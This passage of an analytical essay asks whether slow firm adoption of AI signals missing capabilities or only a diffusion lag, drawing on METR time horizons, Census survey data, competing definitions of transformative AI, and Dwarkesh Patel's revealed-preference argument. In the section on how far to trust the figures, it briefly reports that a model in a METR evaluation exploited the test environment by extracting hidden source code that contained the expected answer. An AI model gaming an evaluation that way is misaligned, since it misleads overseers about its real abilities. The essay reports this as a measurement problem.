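# Whether slow AI adoption means transformative AI is further away or only delays its effects

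## Capability, adoption and impact: what the question asks

Transformative AI is AI whose effects are comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution, though writers differ on whether those effects must already have happened for AI to count as transformative. Forecasters trying to predict when it will arrive look at AI systems' test scores and at how much people and firms use AI. Scores have risen much faster than use. Forecasters disagree about whether this gap means transformative AI is further away than the scores suggest or only that its effects will come late.

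METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), relying on a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, puts GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150 (Epoch AI, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*) and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) at 167 (Epoch AI, *GPT-6 Astra*). In November 2025, 17.3% of US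 firms with employees told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in some business function during the previous two weeks. The share rose to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 25.0% at the start of November, according to the series that the consultancy Kent Applied tabulates in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The other 75% either had not used AI or did not know whether they had.

### How far to trust the figures

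A time horizon means little without its success rate. In February 2026, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) put the tasks that AI agents complete "reliably" at about half an hour of a programmer's time. Even if that had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached only a few hours by November, far short of forty. Most of the remaining difference presumably comes from the required success rate and the choice of tasks. Results can also depend on how evaluators treat cheating. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated the model's attempts to exploit the test environment. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Some critics, including Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argue that horizons are far shorter on real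 research work than on METR's tasks.

Changes in the wording of the Census Bureau's survey make its AI adoption figures hard to compare over time. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and the share that did rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, as Tabarrok (2026) recounts in *AI and Employment*. The Bureau then asked about use in "any of its business functions", and the figure jumped to about 18%. Joining the two series would therefore show a near-doubling that came from the new wording. A smaller break followed in October 2026, when an executive order required the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence"; Willison (2026) prints the successive versions in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. With the new wording, the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to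 13.9%, though IBTimes UK cautions in *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* that nobody has established a link. The wording stayed the same from November 2025 to early October 2026, so neither change affects the rise from 17.3% to 24.6% over that period.

Other surveys give much higher numbers. A Federal Reserve staff note, summarised by TechInformed, compares the Census Bureau's figure of 18% of firms with findings that 41% of workers use generative AI for work and that an estimated 78% of the labour force works at firms that have adopted AI. These figures are fairly compatible, since big firms are more likely to adopt AI and employ more people. Using the Census data, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that the 18% rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The Census series is harder to reconcile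 with the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which reports that more than half of all businesses were paying for an AI product or service in September 2026. Fewer businesses should be paying for AI than using it, so the two counts probably cover rather different sets of firms.

Adoption is slow compared with AI's test scores, but Bengio and colleagues note that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did, with at least 700 million people using leading systems every week. The effects on firms lag further behind the scores. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of the firms actively use AI, but nine in ten executives report no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. Anyone who takes the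 benchmarks at face value should find this lack of reported effects more puzzling than the pace of adoption.

### From capability to impact

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating several stages as one. Suppose a model can reconcile a wholesaler's invoices with its bank records. That is a *capability*, something an AI system can do when a competent person sets it up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. *Deployment* happens when the developer makes the capability available in a product. *Adoption* is the wholesaler's decision to use it. *Diffusion* is the spread of adoption through the economy, in breadth as other firms follow and in depth as the wholesaler hands over more of its accounts. *Economic impact* comes last, when the accounts cost less to keep or the firm employs fewer clerks.

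Each of these stages can run ahead of the next. Developers have models they have not released, so capability can be ahead of deployment, which affects how fast progress appears to be. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses an investigation inside Anthropic in which METR concluded that capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. He concedes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from a single jump.

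AI use can also deepen within firms faster than it spreads to new ones. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that weekly requests to its large reasoning models, per active business user, rose 3.5-fold between late April and late November 2026, while requests of all kinds rose 1.4-fold. Over about the same months, the Census share of firms using AI rose by only about a quarter. OpenAI is counting its own customers, who are hardly typical, but the comparison shows how much growth in use a yes-or-no question can miss.

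Economists often class AI as a *general-purpose technology*, like steam power and electricity. Such a technology is used across many sectors, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. It tends to need complementary investment in reorganisation, training, data and software before it produces economic gains. This need creates a *diffusion lag*, the time between a capability existing and its economic effects appearing.

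### The adoption curve

Diffusion usually traces an S. A few firms start, growth speeds up as others copy them or as suppliers learn to serve them, and then it slows as the pool of remaining firms runs dry. The standard formula is the logistic curve:

$$A(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

Here $A(t)$ is the share of firms using the technology at time $t$, $K$ is the ceiling at which the share levels off, $r$ sets the speed, and $t_0$ is the time when adoption reaches half the ceiling. The slope is $rA(1 - A/K)$, which is largest at $t_0$ and small when few firms have adopted or when nearly all the firms that will adopt have done so.

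Take the two ends of the clean Census stretch, 17.3% in mid-November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026. Two readings are enough to work out $r$ and $t_0$ once somebody has picked a ceiling. They cannot supply the ceiling. Here is the same pair of readings with two different choices of $K$:

| | Ceiling of 100% of firms | Ceiling of 50% of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Speed $r$, per year | 0.50 | 0.69 |
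| Midpoint $t_0$ | end of 2028 | October 2026 |
| Share using AI, late April 2026 | 20.7% | 20.9% |
| Share using AI, October 2027 | 35% | 33% |
| Share using AI, October 2030 | 71% | 47% |

Between the two readings the curves never differ by more than about 0.15 of a percentage point. The survey itself wobbles by far more than that: it dropped from 18.9% to 17.5% between consecutive fortnights in early 2026. So no amount of staring at the past year's data will reveal which curve the economy is on, although by 2030 the curves stand 24 points apart. (More readings of the same early stretch would help less than one might hope, because that is exactly where S-curves with different ceilings look alike.)

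Firms' plans have been a decent guide to AI adoption over short periods. Bonney and colleagues report that, around the turn of the year, firms expected adoption to reach 22% within six months, and the July figure was just below that. But six-month plans contain almost no information about the level at which adoption will plateau.

The ceiling, $K$, is low if AI cannot do what most firms would need from it. If AI can do it but firms are slow to reorganise, $K$ is high and $r$ is modest. $K$ can also rise over time, because a better model can make AI worthwhile for firms that had good reason not to use the previous one.

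### One adoption figure, two explanations

A simple identity holds the pieces together:

**impact date = capability date + diffusion lag**

The equation is true by definition, because the lag is whatever separates the two dates, but it helps show how little a single observation settles. A forecaster can infer from low adoption today that the impact date has not arrived, but not how much of the remaining wait is for capability and how much is lag.

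In a hypothetical world with *capable AI and slow uptake*, existing AI would be worth its cost to 90% of firms, but only 28% of those firms have adopted it, so about 25% of all firms use AI. Systems able to transform the economy arrive in 2028, but firms need another twelve years to reorganize around them, so the impact comes in 2040.

Another scenario combines *less capable AI and quick uptake*. AI is worthwhile for only 30% of firms, but 83% of those have adopted it, so again about 25% of all firms use AI. Transformative systems do not arrive until 2037, but firms adopt them within three years, so the impact also comes in 2040.

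The adoption figure and the date of the impact are the same in both worlds, but the capability dates are nine years apart. That difference might not matter much to an economist planning for unemployment, but it would matter a great deal to somebody worried about what a very capable system could do in the wrong hands or on its own. Telling the worlds apart takes other evidence, such as whether firms are passing up profitable uses of AI or whether models that pass the tests then fail at the job.

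*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, treats capability, deployment and societal transformation as separate targets for a forecast, and attributes part of the disagreement among forecasters to people aiming at different ones. It cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which the report describes as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. On that description, the experts expect a 69-year lag between capability and full deployment. However, respondents seem to have been told to consider feasibility rather than adoption in both questions. If so, the 69-year gap mostly reflects how differently people answer when a question mentions occupations rather than tasks,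 and is a poor estimate of how long diffusion takes.

The terms of this identity need not be independent. A system that could learn a job the way a new employee does might arrive later but need much less reorganisation around it, so the lag could be shorter. Adoption may also affect the capability date.

### Evidence, cause and delay

"Companies aren't buying it, so transformative AI is a long way off." A person who says this could mean any of the following.

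On the *shortfall reading*, slow adoption is evidence that the capability is further off. Firms try the systems on real work and find them inadequate, which reveals a *capability shortfall*, meaning that AI lacks an ability the job needs and benchmarks do not show the lack. The firms' choices correct an observer's estimate of when the capability will arrive, without changing the date itself.

*Slow adoption delays the capability itself.* With fewer customers, AI developers have less revenue to spend on chips and researchers. This would delay the capability even if the firms that chose not to adopt AI had misjudged the product.

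On the *lag reading*, slow adoption only delays AI's effects. The capabilities already exist or are on their way, but firms take years to use them. Slow adoption therefore doesn't change when those capabilities are expected to arrive.

A thought experiment separates these claims. Suppose a government banned AI from every office next year. Adoption would collapse, but the ban would be the known cause, so the collapse would not be evidence about what the systems can do. Developers would still lose the revenue, and if they depend on it, capability would arrive later. The effects on office work would be delayed until the ban was lifted, whatever happened to capability in the meantime. Without a ban, all three claims can be true to different degrees, so each needs its own argument.

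Most of those who take part in the dispute hold one of four positions, or some mixture of them:

- Slow adoption reveals abilities that AI still lacks, so transformative AI is further away than benchmark scores suggest.
- The abilities are here or close, and slow adoption only postpones their effects.
- Economic impact will take decades however fast capabilities grow.
- AI could automate AI research inside the companies that build it before it has spread through the rest of the economy.

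## Defining transformative AI by what it can do or by what it changes

If "transformative AI" means AI that has already changed the economy, slow adoption delays it by definition, whatever the systems can do. That definition sets an *impact-based milestone*, which the world reaches when AI has changed something measurable, such as economic growth. If the term means AI that could change the economy, it sets a *capability-based milestone*, which the world reaches when AI is able to do something, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Slow adoption then affects the expected date only as evidence about the systems, or because it leaves developers with less money. Some of the most influential definitions mix the two kinds of milestone.

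### Definitions by impact

Holden Karnofsky, a funder of AI safety research, gave "transformative AI" its usual meaning in 2016. According to Sarma and colleagues, he defined it as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system that could cause such a change but is not being used does not meet this definition.

"As large as the industrial revolution" is vague, so others have substituted growth rates. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in a 2025 interview that the real benchmark would be the world economy growing at 10% a year. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test of how gradually the change arrives, which Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) quotes. On this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A growth rate $g$ converts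 into a doubling time $T$ as follows:

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

At 3% a year, roughly the recent rate, output doubles in about 23 years. At Nadella's 10%, it doubles in about seven. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

Growth during the industrial revolution fell far short of Nadella's benchmark. In the historical series that Davidson tabulates, world output took 223 years to double in the period ending around 1820 and 33 years in the period ending around 1913, which implies growth of about 0.3% a year and then about 2%. It is fairer to compare the increase in the growth rate, which was roughly sevenfold. A sevenfold increase from 3% would mean growth of about 20% a year, so on this measure Nadella's benchmark is well below a second industrial revolution.

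One advantage of defining transformative AI by output is that statisticians already measure it, but output can stay low while capability rises sharply. In Davidson's growth model, even unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if technology and the stock of physical capital stay fixed. He calls economic measures lagging indicators that may move only after dangerous capabilities exist, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has raised the same objection. Rules could also hold output down. A short forum post, *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, raises the possibility that governments keep AI from changing housing or medicine, so that people have very strong AI tools without everybody getting rich.

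Davidson expects that AI's impact could be either more gradual or more abrupt than the gains in its capability. Regulation and other bottlenecks might spread the effects of a sudden jump in capability over decades. But if firms can adopt more advanced systems more quickly, the effects could arrive more abruptly.

### Definitions by capability

Metaculus, a forecasting site, needs questions it can settle, so it defines its "first general AI system" by a battery of tests. A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, assemble a complicated model car when given suitable robotic hardware, and score highly on a broad exam and on programming problems. A system could meet this definition without anyone buying it. According to Sarma and colleagues, the forecasters' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches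 people across most cognitive work, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They caution that concrete criteria define AGI more narrowly, which probably makes the dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, set a higher bar in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. His "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work on its own for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. Meeting this definition therefore also requires enough computer chips to run those copies.

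The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters, requires a lower level of skill than Amodei does, but across more kinds of work. Its definition of AGI requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AI lagged in a single occupation, such as trial law, this condition could remain unmet for years after AI had met Amodei's definition.

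Another approach breaks general ability into parts. Sarma and colleagues describe a scheme by Dan Hendrycks and others that scores AI on ten cognitive domains against a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory among the critical deficits. If jobs need good memory and AI lacks it, researchers can use such a score to identify the problem without looking at what firms have bought.

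### Definitions that assume somebody uses it

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, *Biological Anchors*, defines transformative AI by its economic impact, but the definition works mostly as a test of capability. AI counts as transformative if using it everywhere it was profitable would speed up world growth about tenfold, to 20–30% a year, whether or not that growth happens. The definition therefore sets aside slow adoption but still takes the cost of the system into account. Slow adoption doesn't change the date of transformative AI if managers have overlooked profitable uses, but it does mean a later date if they have correctly concluded that AI would be unprofitable.

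Davidson adds a time limit. He counts AI as able to "readily" perform a task only if it would be profitable for organisations to do the engineering and change their workflows, and they could finish those changes "within 1 year if they made this one of their priorities", in the wording of Open Philanthropy's published summary.

A model might be able to reconcile a wholesaler's invoices, but if someone would first have to spend three years putting a paper archive in order, it cannot readily do the work. If the preparation would take four months and pay for itself, the model can readily do the work, even if the wholesaler never does the preparation. Davidson therefore considers how hard the AI is to install, but not whether managers bother to install it. This distinction is sensible, but an outsider who sees only that the wholesaler still employs its clerks cannot tell which case applies.

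To add tasks up, Davidson weights each one by what people earned while doing it in 2020:

$$w_T = \frac{\text{total earned while performing task } T}{\text{total earned}}$$

Davidson then separates performing tasks from automating them. If AI could readily perform half of all cognitive tasks, but the world had only enough chips to run one copy, it could not automate those tasks, because one copy cannot replace all the people doing them. He mostly forecasts how many years AI will need to get from readily automating a fifth of cognitive tasks, by value, to readily automating all of them. He values the starting point at about $10 trillion a year, because world output is about $100 trillion, about half of that goes to labour, and a fifth of that half is $10 trillion. AI could add this much if firms deployed it wherever it met his two conditions, so actual growth could be far lower.

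In the same summary, Davidson estimates how far AI had got by 2023. Valuations of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, while automating 1% of cognitive tasks would add about $500 billion a year to output. This suggested to him that AI could readily automate less than 1% of those tasks. Inferring AI's capabilities from its market value is an example of the shortfall reading, and it works only if firms were already making most of the profitable changes. Davidson may well have been right about 2023, when the systems were much weaker, but repeating the calculation today requires assuming an answer to the question in dispute.

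The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defines AGI as AI able to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. This definition describes a capability, since AI could meet it before any firm replaced a worker, but counting whole jobs makes it much more demanding than counting tasks. If every job consisted of 20 tasks, and AI could do 95% of all tasks, with the remaining 5% scattered at random across jobs, it could do all 20 tasks in only 36% of jobs, because $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$. To do 95% of jobs, it would need to do about 99.7% of tasks. In practice, the tasks AI can't do cluster in particular jobs, so the difference is probably smaller, but AI could still do nearly all tasks and be far from able to replace most workers.

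### A survey that asked both ways

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest edition. Some respondents estimate when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimate when "full automation of labor" will be possible, meaning that people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts instructs both groups to think about feasibility, not adoption.

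The table gives the year by which the chance reaches 50% in the pooled answers. The 2022 figures come from Sarma and colleagues and the 2023 figures from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The figures for that survey come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

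| Survey | Machines can do every task | Machines could do every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Both columns give dates for capability. Sarma and colleagues also treat the second as a forecast of deployment, but AI Impacts (2022) asked when "machines could be built" for any occupation.

Read literally, the answers are also nearly impossible to reconcile. An occupation is made of tasks, or is itself one large task, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore become feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence, yet the pooled answers place it half a century or more afterwards. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. According to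 Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so wide, though they think the different definitions and ways of asking may contribute.

Respondents may have factored in adoption despite the instruction not to. "Full automation of labor" sounds like a world in which nobody works, and a hurried reader could easily have estimated when that world would arrive. But if the gap reflected beliefs about how slowly firms change, it should have been fairly stable. It shrank from 104 years to 56 between surveys only two years apart, and it is hard to see what researchers could have learned in that time about how firms reorganise that would nearly halve their estimate.

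Thinking about jobs may also bring to mind requirements that thinking about tasks does not. A machine-learning researcher asked about "every task" may picture a long list of things like benchmark problems, but when asked about every occupation may picture a nurse or a site foreman and remember how much of their day appears on no list. If this explains much of the gap, many AI researchers lean towards the shortfall reading when they have whole jobs in mind. The questionnaire may encourage this, because it asks about several particular occupations before it asks about all of them.

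Some of the distance probably comes from how the medians were calculated. One version of the 2022 question asked for the chance of full automation within 10, 20 and 50 years. If a respondent gave less than 50% for 50 years, the analysts had to extend a fitted curve beyond the last answer to find a median. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting and pooling the curves both require judgement. The raw answers also look rough. In the first edition of the survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median respondent expected a 10% chance of full automation after 50 years, 50% after 100 and 90% after 200. These answers look more like ways of saying "a long time" than estimates of a date.

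So the occupation date deserves less weight than the task date as an estimate, but it is a good reason to distrust the task date when someone quotes it alone. Both dates also call for caution because only about 10% of the researchers invited to the 2024 survey replied and, according to the survey's report, people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

### One history, five dates

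Suppose that in 2029 a developer builds AI that can do any cognitive work at least as well as the best people in the field, and has enough chips to run millions of copies. Running a copy costs more than most office workers earn, so few firms would profit from using it. By 2031 the price has fallen so far that world output would grow by 20% a year if firms used the system everywhere it was profitable. Firms don't use it that widely, partly because even one that moves quickly needs three years to prepare its records and procedures. In 2034 suppliers begin selling a standard conversion that takes ten months and pays for itself, but many firms still put it off. World growth reaches 10% in 2038, and by 2040 the system is so widely used, and working life so different, that historians compare the change with the industrial revolution.

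| Definition | What has to be true | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | The "country of geniuses" exists | 2029 |
| Cotra | Growth would be 20–30% a year if people used AI wherever it was profitable | 2031 |
| Davidson | AI could readily perform all cognitive tasks | 2034 |
| Nadella | The world economy grows by 10% a year | 2038 |
| Karnofsky | A change as large as the industrial revolution has happened | 2040 |

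Five forecasters who foresaw every detail of this history could publish dates 11 years apart because they used different milestones. In 2035, three of them would announce that their milestone had passed, while most offices went on much as before. Confusion over definitions has practical effects. In wargames held in 2024, which Sarma and colleagues cite, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

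Agreeing on a definition would remove those 11 years, but people would still disagree. In October 2026 Cybernews polled 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% said such a system already exists, while 52% said reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. The poll is small, and "a wide range" is open to interpretation, but wording alone is unlikely to explain such a deep split.

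The choice of definition can also hide disagreement. For example, one forecaster might expect the capability in 2029 and broad use by 2032, while another expects the capability in 2037 and broad use by 2040. The first disagrees with the imagined history about how quickly firms will adopt the technology, and the second disagrees about when the capability will arrive. Yet the first forecaster's date matches the history on Amodei's definition (2029), and the second's matches it on Karnofsky's (2040). A forecast has to give both dates to show where it differs from the history.

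## The case that slow adoption reveals missing capabilities

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AGI to take a long time to arrive but to have its effects soon afterwards. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) argued that large companies haven't rebuilt their work around AI because it is hard to get normal human labour out of the models, not because their managers are stodgy. Six months later, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) called diffusion lag "cope for missing capabilities", using a slang word for a comforting excuse. He put the same view to Amodei in person in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

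### Easier to take on than an employee

Patel argues that an AI with a human worker's abilities would be far easier to adopt than a person is to hire. Employers can't easily tell good applicants from bad ones (economists call this a lemons market), and a bad hire is expensive. Even a good hire needs time to learn how the company works. The AI could read all of the company's messages and files in minutes and draw on what its other copies had learned. Once the firm had vetted one copy, it could run as many more as it liked without the risk of getting a bad one. Because firms hire people all the time despite the difficulty, Patel concludes that they must be holding back on AI because it isn't good enough, not because it is too much trouble to install.

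Patel borrows a comparison from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who argues that skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants fit into a new economy almost at once and that AGI will be able to do whatever they do. Byrnes (2025), in *Four ways learning Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, defines AGI as a bundle of chips, algorithms and perhaps remote-controlled robots that can do what ambitious adults do, such as founding companies and learning new skills. He adds that it does not exist yet, and that a language model told to found a company and run it for years would "crash and burn". Byrnes uses the comparison to argue that the economy will adopt such AI with little lag once it arrives. Patel applies it to present systems and infers that, since no AI has settled into the economy like a skilled immigrant, no AI yet has a skilled immigrant's abilities.

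Commenters on a 2024 essay, *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI*, debated whether to compare AI to a new technology or to an educated immigrant. One said that people who make the first comparison will expect AI to take decades to spread, while those who make the second will expect years, months or even weeks. Another pointed out that people had to do all the work of fitting earlier technologies into the economy, whereas a sufficiently able AI could do that work itself. A sceptic questioned whether the median immigrant integrates within months, since hardly any start out running an important desk at an investment bank.

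The sceptic is right that rules can delay even skilled newcomers. A foreign surgeon, for example, may have to requalify before operating. AI would face similar rules and some extra ones, because it cannot hold a licence or sign a contract. But Patel can accept this, because his argument depends only on capable newcomers finding useful work much faster than economies usually absorb new machines, which they do.

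### Learning on the job

Patel suggests that the missing ability is what he calls continual learning, or getting better at a job by doing it. A language model acquires its skills in training, and afterwards the user can do little to improve it except rewrite its instructions. He finds that models do improve during a session, but they lose the improvement when the session ends. When he writes an essay with one, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs are bad, but after he rewrites them and explains what was wrong, its later suggestions are good. Some coding tools keep a written summary of the session to preserve what the model learned, but he has seen one undo an optimisation that had taken real effort because the summary left out the reason for it.

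He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at her first mistake and giving the next student, who has never touched the instrument, notes on what went wrong. Nobody learns to play from the notes, however good they become.

His other example came from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel doesn't dispute that, but he argues that somebody would have to build a training pipeline for the way this laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the next small task, and so on through a job that involves a hundred such judgements a day. A person only needs to be told how to do each task. So automating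 a job could waste money even if AI can learn every task in it.

Most of Patel's first-hand evidence comes from his own podcast. By June 2025 he had spent over a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts and pick out clips for social media, and he rated the models five out of ten at this work. In the February interview he gave them perhaps seven out of ten for choosing clips. He was still hiring people to choose them, because he could not coach a model as he coaches an editor, who spends months learning what he and his audience like. He would bet at even odds that by 2032 an AI video editor will understand those preferences after six months as well as a human would.

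One podcast is a tiny sample, and the marks are his own. But it is a more useful case than its size suggests, because most of the usual causes of delay are missing. The boss is keen and has put in the set-up time, and no procurement department stands in his way. He kept the humans anyway. (Editing may of course depend on taste more than most office work does. Reconciling invoices probably doesn't take six months of getting to know the owner.)

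Patel makes an exception for software. When Amodei said that engineers rarely complain that the model is unfamiliar with their company, Patel replied that a codebase serves as an external memory. A model can read it and learn much of what a new programmer would take months to absorb, and he doubts that many other jobs have such a complete record.

Patel also treats developers' spending as evidence. They pay for simulated environments in which models practise using a web browser or building financial models in Excel, and he asks why they would bother if they expected models to learn on the job soon. He grants that teaching widely used tools once, during training, is efficient, but most jobs also need skills specific to one company. This seems to me the weakest part of his case, or at least the easiest to explain away, because a developer that expected on-the-job learning in three years would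 still want to sell Excel skills in the meantime. Amodei said that Anthropic trains models on many tasks so that they will generalise to others, as earlier models began to do once developers trained them on a broad range of text.

### The argument in numbered premises

Inferring what something is worth to people from what they choose, and not from what they say, is what economists call *revealed preference*. Patel does not set his argument out formally, but it comes to this:

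1. Suppose AI can do a certain job for less than the wage, with the cost of setting it up included.
2. Firms take profits of that kind soon after they become available.
3. Firms have not given the job to AI.
4. So the supposition is false, and AI cannot do the job for less than the wage.

The argument is valid, and premise 3 is hard to dispute for most jobs. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment. The argument depends almost entirely on premise 2, and especially on the word "soon". If firms usually act within six months, their inaction reveals a good deal about models that have been on sale for a year, but it reveals almost nothing if they usually take ten years. Patel's comparison with hiring defends this premise by arguing that firms would adopt capable AI because they already hire people routinely, which is harder. His case therefore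 depends more on how often firms pass up such profits than on any benchmark.

Premise 2 is also harder to apply when the product keeps changing. If a firm tried AI in 2025, found it inadequate and went back to its old methods, its choice is evidence about the 2025 models but may have little bearing on the late-2026 models, which it hasn't tried.

Slow adoption could also mean that AI can do the job but costs more than the worker, rather than that it lacks the ability. The difference matters to forecasters because cheaper chips could remove the cost obstacle without anyone discovering a new way for machines to learn.

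### Trillions in wages, billions in revenue

Patel also argued in December 2025 that if the models were at AGI level, buyers would spend trillions of dollars on them, because knowledge workers earn tens of trillions a year. He wrote that developers' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off", and he took this gap as a measure of how far the models fall short of human workers. In the interview, he used a broader figure of upwards of $50 trillion for people's wages.

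His factor of 10,000 was out of date when he published it. Dividing $50 trillion by 10,000 gives $5 billion, and the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had passed that a year earlier. OpenAI's was about $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026). Amodei told Patel that Anthropic had reached $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. The latest figures are less certain, because *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) relied on unnamed sources and *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) relied on one source for its end-of-July figure. All of these figures are run rates, meaning current revenue scaled up to a full year, or similar measures.

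| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together | $50 trillion divided by the total | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $6 billion | $1 billion | $7 billion | about 7,100 | 3.9 |
| End of 2025 | over $20 billion | about $9 billion | $29 billion | about 1,700 | 3.2 |
| By September 2026 | near $70 billion | over $65 billion | $135 billion | about 370 | 2.6 |

The $50 trillion also covers bricklayers and nurses, whom a language model could not replace no matter how intelligent it was. If knowledge workers earn $20 trillion, near the bottom of Patel's "tens of trillions", the latest factor is about 150.

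A 150-fold or 370-fold gap is still enormous, so the correction doesn't refute his point. But the gap is shrinking too quickly to be a good measure of how far AI is from a human worker, which is a bigger problem for his argument. Combined revenue rose nearly fivefold in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Better models and firms catching up with models that already existed surely both contributed.

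Patel expected that by 2030 developers would have made significant progress on continual learning and would start to earn hundreds of billions of dollars, without having automated all knowledge work. Revenue needs to grow by only about 21% a year from $135 billion to reach $300 billion by the end of 2030, so unless the boom ends, it will probably get there sooner. Patel could fairly reply that $300 billion is only 0.6% of the world's wages, but he tied those revenues to progress on continual learning. If they come without it, AI can earn a great deal while lacking the ability he regards as essential.

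A more basic problem is that revenue depends on price, and the price of AI may be far below the value of the work it replaces. If several developers sold equally good systems and competed until each charged little more than the systems cost to run, a wholesaler might replace a clerk on $50,000 a year with a $500 subscription. If every employer in the world replaced all its workers at 1% of their wages, developers would collect $500 billion and Patel's factor would be 100.

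Employers still pay clerks, so we do not live in that economy. This suggests Patel should cite those wages instead of the revenue figure, because they are direct evidence that AI has not replaced the work. Revenue is noisy in both directions. For example, some of it comes from people who chat with a model at home and would never have paid a person to do the same.

Developers may also be unable to sell as much as customers want. Amodei said he has to commit to data centres a year or two ahead. If he bought $1 trillion a year of computing on the assumption that revenue would keep growing tenfold, and revenue came to $800 billion, Anthropic would go bankrupt. So he buys less and accepts the risk that Anthropic won't be able to meet demand. On this account, low revenue partly reflects cautious orders for computing made a year or two ago.

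A shortage of computing power could reasonably explain low sales, but not low prices. If AI could do a $50,000 job and there was only enough computing power for a few thousand such workers, firms should bid the price up towards $50,000. Developers instead sell subscriptions for a small fraction of a salary, which suggests that most buyers aren't getting a worker's output from them. This isn't conclusive, because developers might be holding prices down to win customers and rationing access with usage limits. It is also hard to attribute low prices to competition and low sales to a shortage at the same time, because competition drives prices down to running costs when there is spare capacity, while a shortage pushes them up.

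Patel gives another reason why impressive models might earn little. In knowledge work, a few top people produce a disproportionate share of the value, partly because one weak contribution can spoil a whole product. People who compare a model with the median worker will therefore overestimate what it can earn. He expects the effect to reverse when models match the best people, and says their impact then "might be quite explosive".

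### Rules that nobody wrote down

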